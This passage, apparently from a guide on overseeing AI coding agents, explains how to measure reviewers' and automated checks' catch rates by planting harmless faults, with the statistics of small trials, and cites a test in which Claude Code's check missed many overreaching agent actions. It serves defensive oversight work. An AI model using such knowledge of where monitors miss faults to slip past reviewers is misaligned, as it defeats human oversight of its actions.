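Automated tests are more useful if a person chooses the cases. Before the agent starts, the shop's developer could write down the expected results for several orders, including one placed at 3 p.m. on the last day of the month. This takes a few minutes and some knowledge of the shop. A test written this way isn't based on the agent's misunderstanding, though the developer may also overlook a case.

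People who inspect diffs also tend to approve fewer dangerous actions, though this may be because they are more careful in general. But a diff leaves out the rest of the program. OpenAI found that an AI reviewer caught more critical problems and raised fewer false alarms when it could also search the project and run the code. Human reviewers would likely benefit from the same access, but each change would take longer to review.

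### Testing a check with planted faults

A company can measure the catch rate of its own checks by planting faults, much as Anthropic did with its testers. The same procedure works for approval prompts, plans and code review:

1. Decide in advance what counts as a catch, such as a reviewer commenting on the fault or refusing the change before it is merged.
2. Write faults like those that have caused trouble before, including some that the automated checks miss. Have someone else confirm that a careful person could find each one with the information available.
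3. Make sure the faults can't do harm. A planted command should appear on the screen but never run, and the server should refuse to merge a planted change.
4. Add a harmless twin for each fault, as Wu, Chen and colleagues did for their commands. Otherwise a reviewer who refuses everything would get a perfect score.
5. Place the faults at random times among ordinary work, ideally one per person. Thirty trials with three developers reveal more about those three than about the company.
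6. Record the result, remove the fault and tell the developer soon afterwards.

The result needs a statement of its uncertainty. If a check misses a share *m* of faults, the chance that it misses none in *n* independent trials is (1 − *m*)^*n*. A check that misses 10% of faults would still get through 30 trials without a miss about 4% of the time (0.9^30). The usual 95% upper limit is the miss rate at which this chance falls to 5%, which is roughly 3 ÷ *n*:

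| Trials without a miss | Miss rate could still be as high as |
|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |

A small test can show that a check is unreliable much more easily than it can show that the check works well. If reviewers catch 12 of 30 planted faults, their true catch rate is probably between 25% and 58%. That range is wide, but even 58% is too low for the company to rely on reviewers alone.

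Developers should agree in advance to be tested with planted faults, without knowing when the tests will happen or exactly what they will involve. Managers should see only the totals, because people who fear for their jobs will refuse to take part or start warning each other. If many developers decline, the company should report how many, since those who agree may be more careful than those who don't. The company also shouldn't send planted faults to outside projects, whose maintainers haven't agreed to be tested.

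A realistic test includes few planted faults. If one request in ten is dangerous during the test but only one in a thousand is dangerous in ordinary work, developers will soon start watching for faults and will catch a larger share than they normally would. The faults should also appear in the developers' own projects, at their normal workload. These conditions make the test slow, so a small company may need months to collect 30 trials. The company can still check its other safeguards in an afternoon, for example by restoring a backup or confirming that the agent can't open a file outside its sandbox that contains a fake password.

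Automated checks need repeated trials too, because their results can vary for the same action. Yang, Zhou and colleagues ran Claude Code's check three times on the same 24 overreaching actions, and it missed 13, 10 and 16 of them.

Test results also go out of date, so a company should repeat the test when it changes its agent, its approval settings or the amount of code each person reviews, and perhaps twice a year otherwise. Small changes in the result mean little. Even if reviewers catch 12 of 30 faults in spring and 18 of 30 in autumn, the difference could be chance.
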